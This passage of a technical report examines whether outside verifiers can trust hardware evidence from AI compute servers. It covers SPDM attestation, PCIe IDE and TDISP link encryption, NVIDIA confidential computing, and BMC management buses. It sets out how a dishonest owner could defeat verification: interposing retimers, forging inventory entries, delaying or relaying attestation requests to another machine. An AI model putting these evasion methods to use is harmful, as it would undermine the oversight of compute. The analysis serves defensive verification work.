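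The answer could also vary between Helios racks. AMD describes Helios as a reference design that other companies use to build their own branded systems, and those companies may choose different management parts. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) reported that shipments would start at the end of the third quarter of 2026, so any racks that customers now have are only a few months old.

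### HPE's component check

According to HPE's *iLO and the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM)*, HPE's BMC, called iLO, uses SPDM to authenticate PCIe option cards and the drives that connect directly to the CPU. The feature is available in servers already on sale, starting with version 1.10 of iLO 6. An administrator can set the server to stop booting if a part fails the check.

HPE leaves the check off by default because it does not expect every part to support SPDM. Once an administrator turns it on, a single unsupported part changes the server's overall security status to "Risk", which gives the administrator a reason to turn the check off. HPE's list of covered parts omits retimers, CPLDs and power supplies.

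The check is also designed for the owner. iLO examines the device's evidence and reports whether verification succeeded, so an outsider who reads the result has to trust the owner's BMC. HPE documents a request for signed measurements, which can include a random number. In its examples, however, the "SignedMeasurements" field contains only the device's four digests joined together, and no signature. The field's value is the same with and without a random number, whereas a signature covering the random number would change.

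This may be a simplified example. But if real servers return the same thing, an outside verifier could not confirm that the digests came from the device or were recent. The feature is worth testing on an actual machine before anyone relies on it. HPE also exposes the trusted platform module's measurements of iLO's own firmware, so the BMC is at least partly measured.

### Cloud companies that build their own servers

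Microsoft's outline of its Azure security hardware, *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025), shows a control module that contains the management controller and the platform's root of trust, along with Caliptra and a chip that protects cryptographic keys. Of these, Kelly describes only the key-protection chip as deployed in all new Azure servers in 2025. The talk does not cover Microsoft's accelerator servers part by part, so it does not show which of their components sign evidence.

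Google employees helped write both Open Compute Project specifications, and Google was a founder of Caliptra. Google, Amazon and Huawei also design their own AI chips, which makes verification harder. The Open Compute Project notes that the organisation that gives a device its identity is sometimes also its owner. In that case, the company being verified may hold the manufacturer's signing keys, and could certify a false device or approve firmware that reports false information. A verifier would need some control over how the company issues certificates, or evidence that does not depend on the company's keys.

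### Caliptra adoption

Caliptra could eventually make roots of trust more common. The CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open chip designs, hosts the project. The alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) gives CPUs, GPUs and solid-state drives as examples of target devices. ABI Research lists Intel, Marvell, Microchip, Cisco and Western Digital among the core members, besides the four founders.

There is much less public evidence about finished chips. In *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, Bryankel (2025) refers to "broad adoption" but names no chip that contains Caliptra. Axiado has built Caliptra into its server-control chip and demonstrated it with platforms that use two generations of AMD's EPYC server CPUs. This is a vendor's account of a demonstration and does not establish that any AI server uses the chip.

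Size may limit which parts can adopt the design. Kelly counts 1,640,145 logic gates in the full Caliptra 2 subsystem, excluding memory. That is a tiny addition to a GPU but probably too much for a small CPLD. Caliptra therefore seems more likely to improve the evidence from large chips, many of which can already sign, than to enable the cheapest chips to provide cryptographic evidence.

Work on the design continues, and the programme for an October 2026 summit (CHIPS Alliance, 2026) includes a proposal to let data-centre operators and their tenants add their own identity certificates to devices. Each device would tie the new keys to its own existing identity and measured firmware. The developers expect this mechanism to become part of SPDM 1.5, and early adopters can already use it through vendor-defined messages. A verifier of a governed system might use it to enrol every chip at installation.

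In another session in the programme, Phadke of Microsoft and Costa of KonaSense propose measuring each software package in BMC firmware separately. Makers normally sign and measure the firmware as one large image, so a verifier that sees an unfamiliar digest cannot tell whether the server builder changed one harmless package or replaced the whole image.

### Requirements, capabilities and deployed features

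In the table, "not examined" means that the company's product documents still need checking. It does not mean that the company publishes nothing.

| Product or document | What the public evidence describes | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Compute Project specification | Signed answers to challenges compulsory, signed measurements recommended | Requirement | June 2023 |
| Astera Labs retimers and switches | Secure boot for both, attestation for switches | Recommendation, no product named | Undated |
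| Microchip storage products | Built-in security in the next generation | Plan | February 2020 |
| Broadcom, Microchip and Marvell PCIe switches | Not examined | – | – |
| Lattice Mach-NX | Root of trust for a server | Demonstrated capability | April 2023 |
| Other Lattice, Microchip and AMD programmable logic for server boards | Not examined | – | – |
| AMD Alveo MA35D | Firmware digests without signatures | Product feature | 2023 |
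| AMD Instinct MI325X | Firmware versions | No document on signed evidence found | August 2025 |
| AMD Helios | Device attestation, parts not named | Claimed capability | July 2026 |
| HPE servers with iLO 6 | BMC checks option cards and some drives | Shipped feature, off by default | Undated |
| Microsoft Azure servers | Key-protection chip in all new servers | Deployed, but no part-by-part account of attestation | 2025 |
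| Axiado control chip | Built-in Caliptra | Demonstrated capability | Undated |
| Google, Amazon and Huawei accelerator servers | Not examined | – | – |

A buyer or verifier could start by asking the maker of any of these parts for a conformance statement. The Open Compute Project requires the maker of a compliant device to explain in writing how the device meets the requirements and which of the recommendations it follows. If the maker cannot supply this statement, the device probably does not comply.

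## Protocol analysis: what link encryption protects when a retimer or switch sits in the path

Few makers of retimers or PCIe switches document that their chips can produce signed evidence, yet these chips carry data between CPUs, GPUs and network adapters. Encryption can reduce the need to trust them. If the chips at the two ends of a path encrypt their traffic, a chip in the middle cannot read the contents or change them unnoticed. PCIe's optional Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) feature does this. It can protect the data well, but it gives an outside verifier almost no evidence about how the machine is wired.

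### The retimer as interposer

An interposer is a device inserted between two chips to read or change what passes between them. A retimer already sits in that position. Astera Labs' *PCI Express® Retimers vs. Redrivers* contrasts it with a redriver, a simpler chip that only amplifies a weak signal. A retimer recovers the bits and transmits a fresh copy, which divides the link into two electrical segments, so the retimer sends every bit that the GPU receives from the CPU.

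A PCIe port can have three layers. The physical layer moves bits, the data link layer checks that packets arrive intact, and the transaction layer handles requests, such as writing bytes to an address. According to Astera Labs' *FAQs*, a switch has all three layers at each port but a retimer has only the physical one. Software has no address for the retimer, so the usual list of a server's PCIe devices omits it.

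The endpoints may still get a hint that a retimer is present. When a link starts up, its two ends go through training, in which they settle the speed and the number of lanes (parallel signal paths). A retimer participates fully in training (Texas Instruments, 2021) and can also signal its presence then, which an endpoint may record. But a hostile retimer could omit the signal, and the record is unsigned status data.

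An ordinary retimer has no transaction layer, so although it sits in the link's path, its circuits may give its firmware no way to find and alter one packet in a stream of 32 billion bits per second on each lane. Hostile firmware in a commercial retimer might only be able to corrupt, interrupt or slow the link. A purpose-built interposer in the same place could do more, and a verifier should plan for one because an owner can substitute it for a retimer that has no signed identity.

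### How IDE protects a packet

IDE operates between the transaction layer and the data link layer, according to *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. IDE therefore protects whole packets but does not control anything in the layers below, including link training.

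The two ends first need shared keys. Intel (2025) documents the sequence in its specification for TDX Connect, a system for attaching devices to protected virtual machines. For a GPU, the sequence is as follows.

1. The CPU side asks the GPU, over SPDM, which protocol versions, functions and algorithms it supports, and the two settle on a common set.
2. The GPU sends its certificate chain.
3. The two sides carry out a key exchange and open an encrypted SPDM session. Chips in the path carry these messages but cannot work out the session key from them.
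4. Inside that session, the CPU side sends the GPU the keys for the PCIe traffic. The GPU confirms that it has loaded them, and a further message tells it to start using them.
5. Both ends then encrypt and check the packets.

Packets fall into three sub-streams in each direction: requests that need no reply (mostly writes), requests that need one (such as reads), and the replies. For each packet the sender computes, in outline,

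(ciphertext, authentication tag) = AES-GCM(key, n, header, payload)

where n is the packet's number in its sub-stream. AES-GCM is a standard method that encrypts data and produces a short tag for detecting changes. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, explains that IDE encrypts the payload and authenticates the entire packet. The header, which gives the packet's type, length and destination, normally stays readable. One tag can cover several packets, which saves bandwidth.

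The receiver keeps its own count of packets and recomputes each tag. If someone changes a single bit in transit, the tags do not match. If someone removes packet 500, the receiver checks packet 501 as if it were number 500, and the check fails. A replayed packet fails for the same reason. After a failure, the stream can move from a secure to an insecure state, according to the chip-industry website SemiWiki.

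### Link IDE and selective IDE

IDE has two forms, which Solomon (2023) explains in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*. Link IDE protects a single hop between two directly connected ports. If a switch stands between the CPU and the GPU, the CPU shares one set of keys with the switch, and the switch shares another set with the GPU. The switch decrypts each packet, routes it, and encrypts it again. Under selective IDE, the CPU and the GPU share the keys, so the switch can read the header to route the packet but has no key for the payload. One physical link can carry both kinds of stream.

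A retimer does not count as a hop, because it has no transaction layer. Both forms of IDE pass through it encrypted.

Selective IDE is better for confidentiality, but link IDE provides a little more evidence about wiring. Solomon notes that if two ports expect a direct connection and someone adds a malicious switch between them, link IDE setup will fail. Selective IDE is meant to work across switches, so an extra one would not make its setup fail.

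The first version of the TDX Connect specification (Intel, 2023) treats switches as untrusted and requires selective IDE for any device that connects to a protected virtual machine through TDISP. The server's layout also affects whether encryption is available. In that version, a group of 16 lanes supports up to four IDE streams, but none if the designer splits it into eight two-lane ports.

### TDISP from unlocked to running

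A protected virtual machine is one whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host's own administrator. By default a GPU cannot access that memory. The virtual machine has to encrypt its data, copy it into a shared buffer and let the GPU fetch it from there, which is slow. TDISP, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, allows direct access under controlled conditions. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected area that the virtual machine runs in.)

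The process involves security managers in the CPU and the device, and the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines. The hypervisor carries the protocol's messages between the two managers but cannot read or forge them, because the managers encrypt them. The device goes through the following states.

- **Unlocked.** The hypervisor configures the device. Nobody should put confidential data in it yet.
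- **Locked.** On request, the device checks its configuration and locks it. The virtual machine then examines the device's certificates, its signed measurements, and a report of its configuration and memory ranges. The hypervisor delivers these documents, but the CPU's security manager keeps a digest of each, so the virtual machine can detect a substitution.
- **Running.** If the virtual machine accepts the device, the CPU activates the memory mappings and sends a start message. The device and the virtual machine can now access each other's protected memory over selective IDE.
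- **Error.** A forbidden change to the configuration, or another security failure, puts the device here. It must then refuse the virtual machine's requests and expose none of its data.

*Verification of PCIe's TDISP for Device Interface Security* (Makhija, 2025) lists the loss of IDE's secure state among TDISP's error conditions. A hostile retimer could probably corrupt a single packet to trigger this error and interrupt work.

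TDISP gives an outside verifier another way to get signed evidence. In Intel's design, the virtual machine can request new measurements from the device using a random number it chooses. The device signs the measurements themselves so that a compromised component that manages only the encrypted session cannot forge them. The owner's hypervisor still has to carry the request, and it can disconnect the device at any time.

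### One transfer under three kinds of protection

Suppose a CPU writes 1 GiB of model weights to a GPU in packets that each carry 256 bytes of data. The transfer takes 2³⁰ / 2⁸ = 4,194,304 packets. One hostile chip, either a retimer or a switch, sits in the path and has whatever circuits it needs to handle packets.

Without encryption, a hostile retimer can copy all the weights and the addresses they go to. It can also change them, because PCIe's ordinary checksums involve no secret and the retimer can recompute them. Dropping a packet unnoticed is harder, because the data link layer numbers its packets and requires acknowledgements, so the retimer would have to forge some of that traffic. A switch, however, is the legitimate end of the CPU's link, so it can acknowledge a write and then discard it. The CPU would receive no error, because PCIe writes get no reply from their final destination.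 The switch could also send a copy of the weights to another device.

Link IDE encrypts the payloads, so the retimer cannot read them. It can still read the headers and count the packets, which reveals that about 1 GiB went to the GPU and when. If it changes or removes a packet, a tag check fails. Link IDE gives almost no protection against a switch that holds the keys for both hops. The switch normally decrypts the weights and can copy, alter or discard them before encrypting the next hop. Both endpoints have valid encrypted links, so neither detects a problem. The security of the weights then depends on the switch's firmware, and NVIDIA's published inventories show no root of trust for the two motherboard switches in the DGX H100.

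Under selective IDE, the switch, much like the retimer, can read the headers but not the weights, and the GPU can detect changes. Dropped packets are a small exception, because the GPU detects the loss only when a later packet in the same sub-stream arrives. If the switch drops the final packets of the transfer, the GPU may not notice until more data arrives.

| Protection | Hostile chip | Can read | Can change | Can drop | Can delay or slow |
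|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Retimer | Everything | Yes | Yes, with forged link traffic | Yes |
| None | Switch | Everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Link IDE | Retimer | Headers, sizes, timing | No, the receiver detects it | Only until the next packet arrives | Yes |
| Link IDE | Switch with keys for both hops | Everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selective IDE | Retimer | Headers, sizes, timing | No, the receiver detects it | Only until the next packet arrives | Yes |
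| Selective IDE | Switch | Headers, sizes, timing | No, the receiver detects it | Only until the next packet arrives | Yes |

Neither form of IDE prevents a slowdown, because every packet on a slowed link still passes its tag check. A PCIe 5.0 link with 16 lanes carries about 63 GB/s in each direction, so the transfer takes about 17 milliseconds, ignoring packet overheads. If a retimer interfered with training so that only eight lanes came up, the transfer would take about 34 milliseconds. With a single lane, it would take about 270 milliseconds.

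The table also assumes that the hostile party controls only the chip in the middle. In a governed system, the owner may also control the software on the CPU and could then read the weights before IDE encrypts them. Link encryption helps an outside verifier only if the verifier has checked the software running at both ends of the link.

### What an encrypted link leaves unproved

A working selective IDE stream is good evidence that two particular devices hold the same keys. Intel's 2023 specification allows "any topology of bridges and switches" between them, so the stream is the same at the endpoints whether the path has no switches or three. Retimers do not affect it either.

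The stream also doesn't establish where the devices are. A verifier might try to bound the distance between them by measuring delay, but a retimer makes the bound less precise. According to Texas Instruments, PCIe 4.0 allows a retimer to add up to 64 nanoseconds. A signal takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel one metre of cable, so allowing for one retimer at that limit adds roughly 13 metres to the bound. An owner with a faster retimer could use the unused delay for a longer cable and put the GPU in another rack.

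Link width and traffic volume matter if a rule limits the bandwidth between chips. Link training sets the width in a layer below IDE. The endpoints count packets, but only to check the tags. Intel's specification lists six items in the evidence that a virtual machine receives about a device: device details, the SPDM policy, the TDISP policy, session data, the certificate chain and the signed measurements. None is defined as a record of link width or traffic. The hardware must already keep packet counts, so a verifier could ask makers to sign them, but IDE does not currently give them to outsiders. IDE also provides no evidence about unauthorised links elsewhere in the machine.

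It is less clear whether the GPU can identify the CPU it is connected to. Solomon writes that TDISP uses a method that authenticates both parties. But none of the SPDM messages that Intel listed as supported in 2023 lets the device request the host's certificate. On such a system, a GPU would probably set up an encrypted link with any host that followed the protocol, so a rule that tied GPUs to approved servers would need some other check.

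### The flaws disclosed in December 2025

On 9 December 2025 the PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, disclosed three flaws that four Intel employees had found in IDE. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaws affect PCIe 5.0 and later versions. They are in the specification itself, so products from different makers can share them. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) describes all three. Two involve request tags, which match replies to requests and are unrelated to the authentication tags in AES-GCM.

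CVE-2025-9612, or "Forbidden IDE Reordering", arises because the specification gives too little guidance on packet order and unique request tags. An attacker on the link may be able to replay or reorder encrypted packets without detection, causing the receiver to use stale data. Separate counters for each sub-stream may contribute, since they cannot by themselves establish the order of packets across sub-streams.

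CVE-2025-9613, "Completion Timeout Redirection", concerns requests that go unanswered. When a request times out, the requester may reuse its tag for a new request. A late reply to the first request can then match the second, and AMD warns that the reply may reach the wrong security context.

CVE-2025-9614, "Delayed Posted Redirection", can occur when a device moves from one protected virtual machine to another. If the system does not fully clear the old traffic and change the keys, a delayed write from the first virtual machine may take effect in the second.

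These flaws all seem to involve delay. IDE was never meant to stop a retimer or switch from holding packets back, and the flaws could allow such delays to result in wrong or misdirected data. None of the notices describes a demonstrated attack.

The flaws have low severity scores, 1.8 out of 10 on the current scale and 3.0 on the previous one. The CERT Coordination Center says the attacker needs physical or low-level access to the PCIe interface. An advisory from Intel (2025) assumes an attacker with privileged control of the system software and rates the attack's complexity as high. These conditions make the flaws minor for most companies, but an owner under verification already has both kinds of access. Only the complexity remains as an obstacle, so the scores understate the risk for a governed system.

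Manufacturers are to apply an erratum to the PCIe 6.0 standard. The PCI-SIG has also drafted a change, "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement", which will be part of versions 6.5 and 7.1. Manufacturers can apply it to 5.x systems too. Intel has published guidance on each flaw and recommends the first production release of TDX Connect as an additional defence against the third flaw. Server owners should receive the corrections as firmware updates. They decide when to install them, so a verifier would need to check the measurements for a corrected version.

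Intel lists its Xeon 6 processors with P-cores (its high-performance cores) as affected, and AMD believes its EPYC 9005 processors may be affected too. The CERT Coordination Center's list of 25 organisations marks NVIDIA as not affected, without explanation, and gives the status of 19 others as unknown. The list does not include Broadcom, Microchip or Marvell, all of which make PCIe switches.

### Hopper: encryption in software

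NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs, introduced with the Hopper generation, protects PCIe traffic without IDE. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how it works by instrumenting NVIDIA's drivers on a server with H100 GPUs and AMD processors. They tested one GPU at a time because their server did not support the multi-GPU configuration.

The GPU driver in the protected virtual machine opens an SPDM session with the GPU, and the two agree on a master secret. They derive 44 keys from it, including 32 for the engines that copy data in bulk. To send data, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a staging buffer in unprotected memory. The GPU fetches the buffer over PCIe and decrypts the contents in its own protected memory. Each channel keeps a counter that increases with every operation, so a replayed message fails its check.

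This protects the contents of a buffer but not every packet on the link, and Gu and colleagues found several gaps. The channel for management commands encrypts the commands but leaves most of the information about the queue unencrypted. An attacker could track when the driver issues commands, and might also reorder, repeat or omit them by altering the queue's pointers. When the driver asks the GPU to erase memory, it signs the commands but does not encrypt them, and the signal that the job is complete has no protection. The timing of some transfers also revealed information about their size.

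Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the host. But the GPU reads these buffers across PCIe, so a retimer or switch in the path would have access to much of the same plaintext. The researchers could not assess the largest category of traffic, from NVIDIA's CUDA computing software, because much of that software is closed source. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

### Protected PCIe mode and NVLink

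NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode, for Hopper servers in which several GPUs work together, protects traffic between the CPU and the GPUs. According to NVIDIA's release notes, traffic between GPUs over NVLink and NVSwitch is not encrypted. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attack could therefore compromise that data. The reply confirmed that it could, but gave three reasons why such an attack would be difficult.

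NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to obtain equipment that can decode it. The attacker would probably also have to modify the circuit board to attach the equipment. This might disturb the signal enough to slow the link or corrupt data, which the user might notice. The reply described the mode as an explicit trade-off between performance and security to meet customer demand.

These arguments are reasonable if the attacker is a thief in someone else's data centre, but weaker if the suspect is the owner, who can work on the board for months and has no reason to report a slow link. The reply's first two points also include the qualifiers "I assume" and "probably". The owner may not need to tap the wires, because each NVSwitch handles the data unencrypted. NVIDIA provides signed measurements for those switches, so a verifier has some evidence about their firmware but no equivalent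 evidence about the wires.

### Blackwell and Vera Rubin

NVIDIA describes Blackwell as its first GPU to support trusted I/O, the direct, encrypted connection that IDE and TDISP provide. The company says Blackwell also encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware. NVIDIA says confidential computing in the Vera Rubin rack, announced in January 2026, covers the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. If this works as described, it closes the largest gap in Protected PCIe mode.

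These product descriptions do not make clear whether an NVLink switch forwards data it cannot read, as under selective IDE, or decrypts it at each hop, as under link IDE. NVIDIA's recent switches can add numbers from several GPUs as the data passes through, which with ordinary methods requires reading the numbers. The switch therefore probably has access to the plaintext of at least that traffic, and a verifier would have to rely on the switch's signed measurements. Independent tests would help, but trusted I/O was disabled or unavailable on the machine Gu and colleagues used.

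PCIe encryption (IDE) also covers less of the newer racks. In the GB200 and Vera Rubin designs, the CPUs and GPUs communicate over NVLink-C2C, a version of NVLink, so IDE would mainly protect connections to network adapters and drives.

### Support in current CPUs and GPUs

A direct encrypted connection needs support from the CPU, the device, their firmware and the hypervisor. Intel announced hardware support for TDX Connect in its Xeon 6 processors with P-cores, but said customers would also need suitable PCIe devices and host software. It also said NVIDIA planned to support TDX Connect on Blackwell. In a December 2025 advisory, Intel still expected the first production release to come with version 2.1 of the TDX software module. Intel (2026) promotes TDX Connect for protecting AI workloads, which suggests progress but does not show which servers have it switched on.

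AMD's equivalent is called SEV-TIO. Linux, which runs on most AI servers, gained support for trusted I/O only in version 6.19, released in February 2026, according to Gu and colleagues. Many servers run older versions for years, so a machine with chips that support trusted I/O may still lack the software to use it.

| Product | IDE and TDISP | Status of the evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon 6 with P-cores | Hardware supports both | Production software expected | December 2025 |
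| AMD EPYC 9005 | IDE, and TDISP through SEV-TIO | AMD lists it as possibly affected by the IDE flaws | December 2025 |
| NVIDIA Hopper GPUs | Not used; encryption in software | Tested on an H100 | 2026 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | Both, according to NVIDIA | Product description, no independent test found | 2025 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin rack | Protection across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink, according to NVIDIA | Product description, no independent test found | January 2026 |
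| AMD Helios rack | Encrypted links, according to AMD | Claimed capability, details not given | July 2026 |

A verifier cannot infer from a server's model number that its links are encrypted, because the owner can leave the feature off. Software that the verifier has checked, running inside a protected virtual machine, could provide better evidence. It could report that it examined the GPU's signed measurements and accepted the GPU through TDISP. It would have to repeat the check after every restart or disconnection, since the owner can use the hypervisor to return the GPU to the unlocked state at any time.

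## Protocol analysis: the management buses that control and describe the server

Sideband buses are the slow connections that carry management traffic inside a server. The BMC uses them to set voltages, update firmware, read temperatures and identify the server's parts. PCIe encryption (IDE) does not cover these buses. Most of their traffic has no cryptographic protection, yet it supplies much of the inventory that an outside verifier sees.

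### I2C, SMBus and I3C

I2C connects several chips with two shared wires, one for a clock and one for data. SMBus is a closely related standard for managing computers. *The SMBus Protocol*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the SMBus messages. A BMC reads one byte from a temperature sensor in five steps.

1. The BMC signals a start and sends the sensor's seven-bit address, followed by a bit that means "write".
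2. The sensor acknowledges with a single bit.
3. The BMC sends a command byte, which selects a register in the sensor, and the sensor acknowledges again.
4. The BMC signals a second start and repeats the address, this time with a bit that means "read".
5. The sensor acknowledges and sends its data, such as 45 for 45°C. The BMC then ends the exchange.

Nothing in this exchange proves which chip sent the command or which chip replied. If another chip acknowledges the sensor's address and supplies a byte, the BMC will accept it as the temperature. Similarly, a voltage regulator cannot distinguish a well-formed command sent by the BMC from one sent by another chip on the same wires. SMBus has an optional error check, an extra byte computed from the rest of the message. It detects errors caused by electrical noise, but the formula is public and uses no key, so a chip that changes the message can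 recompute the byte.

Inexpensive equipment is enough to put a device in the middle of such a bus. *SentryBus* (2026) describes a test bench that uses an RP2040, a cheap microcontroller, as an I2C interposer between a small computer and a pulse sensor. The protocol is the same, although the test bench is not server hardware.

I3C is a newer bus designed to replace I2C. It is faster, assigns addresses automatically, and lets a device interrupt the controller over the same two wires. Each device has a longer identifying number, but sends it unsigned, so a substitute could send the same one. Any authentication has to come from a protocol that runs over I3C. In the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra SPDM VDM Commands*, for example, I3C is only the physical layer, and it carries MCTP messages with SPDM inside them.

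### Commands and data on the buses

Voltage regulators often use PMBus, a power-management protocol based on I2C. On the Supermicro motherboard that Chen and Oswald (2023) studied, PMBus connects the regulators to both the CPU and the BMC, so they could disturb the CPU's voltage through the BMC. Reset commands often take a similar path, from the BMC to a register in the CPLD that controls resets.

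The BMC also distributes firmware. NVIDIA's *Updating the PCIe Retimers on the Motherboard Tray* describes how to update both motherboard retimers in a DGX H100 through the BMC, and its sample update takes nine seconds. The guide does not specify the bus, but retimers commonly have an I2C or SMBus management port, as do many CPLDs.

In the other direction, the BMC receives sensor readings. A configuration file that Google publishes for HGX, NVIDIA's GPU baseboard, defines 18 temperature readings and 11 power readings. A verifier might want to use the power readings to estimate how hard the GPUs are working, but the owner could change the readings.

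Each major board has an identity chip, a small memory chip that stores the board's serial number and other details. The BMC reads it much as it reads the temperature sensor. The usual data format has checksums but no signature, so an owner can change the serial number by replacing the chip, or by rewriting it if the board doesn't write-protect it.

### How the BMC assembles an inventory

OpenBMC, open-source firmware for BMCs, is a good example because its design is public. At start-up, the BMC scans its buses and reads the identity chips. A service called Entity Manager then compares the results with configuration files that describe the expected boards. When the results meet a file's condition, the service creates inventory entries.

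Some values in these entries come from the hardware and others from the file. In Google's HGX file, the part number and serial number are placeholders that the BMC fills in at runtime. The manufacturer ("NVIDIA") and the health status ("OK") are fixed text, although the BMC may later replace the status with a real reading.

The same file lists eight PCIe retimers, all under the identifier of the baseboard's FPGA. The condition for creating the FPGA's entry is "TRUE", so the BMC apparently creates it without checking that the FPGA is present, and the retimer entries depend on that entry. An inventory that lists eight retimers may therefore show only that the file's author expected eight.

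The BMC collects replies from devices that can respond to its queries. *Redfish SPDM Attestation Support* (Sun, 2023) proposed a way for OpenBMC to also collect certificates and signed measurements. The BMC has to attach each device's evidence to the right inventory entry, but Sun found "no universal way" to do this for PCIe devices, so each vendor has to write its own method. A valid signed report could be attached to the wrong entry, by mistake or on purpose.

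The BMC publishes the result through Redfish. Redfish can encrypt the connection, but Sun notes that OpenBMC lets its users replace the web server's certificate. An encrypted connection therefore shows only that the verifier has reached a machine with a key the owner chose. That machine could be a proxy that edits the inventory after the BMC has reported it correctly.

| Step | How a dishonest owner could alter the answer |
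|---|---|
| The BMC reads the identity chips | Rewrite or replace a chip, or change its reply on the bus |
| Entity Manager applies the configuration files | Edit a file, if the owner builds the BMC's firmware or can bypass its signature check |
| Devices reply with versions and readings | Reprogram the device, or a chip that answers on its behalf |
| The BMC matches replies to entries | Attach a reply to the wrong part |
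| The BMC merges in the HMC's records | Edit the records in either controller |
| The BMC publishes through Redfish | Put a proxy in front of the BMC |

Signed measurements of the BMC help with some of these steps. If the BMC's eRoT reports approved firmware, the owner has probably not edited the configuration files or the matching software. But a genuine BMC will still report a false serial number if it reads one from an identity chip. The inventory also has no signature linking it to the BMC that the eRoT measured.

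### MCTP addresses and bridges

MCTP carries management messages across several kinds of bus. DMTF's *MCTP Base Specification* gives each endpoint an 8-bit ID, which works like an IP address. A chip called the bus owner assigns the IDs, and bridges forward messages from one bus to another without interpreting them. For example, a message might leave the BMC over PCIe and arrive over I2C. Endpoint IDs are unique only within one MCTP network, and several networks in one server can use the same IDs.

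An endpoint ID is therefore a temporary address and does not identify a particular chip. In an example from *mctpd Usage Description*, a guide to openUBMC, another open-source BMC firmware, a different controller assigns the BMC's ID, and the BMC fetches a new routing table from that controller every five seconds. OpenBMC's *mctp kernel* lists "customisable routing/bridging configurations" among its requirements. Anyone who controls the BMC's software can therefore change which device a given ID reaches.

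DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) over MCTP Binding Specification* (2023) assigns SPDM message type 5 in MCTP. The requester and the device identify each other by endpoint ID, and the messages have no overall integrity check. SPDM's signatures can make up for the missing check, but they cover only the SPDM messages, not the MCTP addresses around them. If endpoint 12 returns a valid report, a verifier can tell which key signed it, but not which bus the device is on or which machine it is in.

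### The BMC as relay

A remote verifier usually requests signed measurements through the BMC. OpenBMC's interface for these requests takes a random number, a list of the measurements wanted and the certificate slot to use. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, for example, describes how a client can use the BMC on a BlueField DPU to fetch reports from both of the DPU's roots of trust.

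A dishonest BMC cannot forge a fresh report if the verifier requests a signature. Under DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), the device then signs the whole request together with the whole reply, so the verifier's check fails if the BMC changes a digest or reuses an old report. The signed copy of the request also shows whether the BMC asked the device for fewer measurements than the verifier wanted. If the verifier does not request a signature, the request contains no random number and the BMC can rewrite the reply undetected.

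The BMC can still withhold a report. SPDM allows a device to reply that it is busy, needs more time or does not support a request. Outside a secure session these replies are unsigned, so the BMC can forge them. A device that needs more time gives the wait as a power of two in microseconds, so an exponent of 8 means 256 microseconds and an exponent of 30 would mean about 18 minutes. The BMC can also return reports only from the parts that will pass and attribute the missing ones to a fault.

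A delayed response is harder to detect as an attack than a missing one. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) describes attacks in which the attacker delays an attestation request until the attack has achieved its goal. Suppose a verifier sends a random number at 12:00 and receives a valid report at 12:10. The device must have signed the report between those times, but the BMC could have held the request for nine minutes while the owner restarted the part with approved firmware. Slow responses may also look normal. NVIDIA's BlueField interface, for example, first returns a task, which the client has to check repeatedly until it finishes. The interface also logs every request, so an owner who watches the log learns when a check begins.

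A strict deadline helps, but some devices measure their firmware only when they start. Until the next reset, they sign the old digests together with each new random number. If a verifier wants new measurements from such a device, DMTF requires it to have the device reset first, and the owner's equipment would normally carry out the reset. NVIDIA (2025) does not include fresh measurement among the three SPDM capabilities it lists for its network devices, so their reports probably describe the firmware as of the last reset.

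### A genuine device in another machine

A dishonest BMC can also send the request to a different device. Suppose the BMC in server A receives a request meant for one of its GPUs and forwards it over the network to server B. A genuine GPU there signs a report, and server A's BMC returns it. The signature, random number and firmware digests are all correct, but the report describes a GPU in the wrong machine.

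In a cuckoo attack, the verifier can confirm that it is communicating with a genuine TPM, but not that the TPM is the intended one. *simTPM* (2019) credits Parno with first identifying this problem for TPMs. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) recounts a distinction between existence checking, which establishes that a genuine security module answered, and residence checking, which establishes that the module is inside a specific device. Ordinary attestation provides only existence checking.

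As one defence, *simTPM* mentions that the verifier can know the intended chip's public key in advance. This works well against substitutes. If a verifier recorded the keys of eight GPUs at installation, no ninth GPU can stand in for one of them, provided each GPU has its own key. DMTF strongly recommends unique keys but leaves key generation to the maker.

Recorded keys are much less useful if the owner moves the original GPU. It could work in an undeclared cluster and still answer every request that server A's BMC forwards to it. Its key, firmware and serial number would match the verifier's records. For a rule about how many GPUs may work together, this is probably the more serious problem, because the owner doesn't need extra GPUs or have to break any cryptography.

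Connecting a cable directly to the server doesn't solve the problem either. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) points out that software on the machine can relay messages arriving over a cable unless the port connects directly to the root of trust. In the NVIDIA systems with documented attestation routes, requests go through a BMC or an operating system first.

Researchers are still working on the problem of relayed reports. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers a verifier that accepts a genuine report from one machine together with an organisation's certificates from another. *PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes tying the report to the machine that received the request.

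### SPDM secure sessions

The SPDM sessions that set up the keys for IDE can also protect requests for measurements. The device can check the requester's identity when a session starts. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) notes that this has been the recommended method since SPDM version 1.2.

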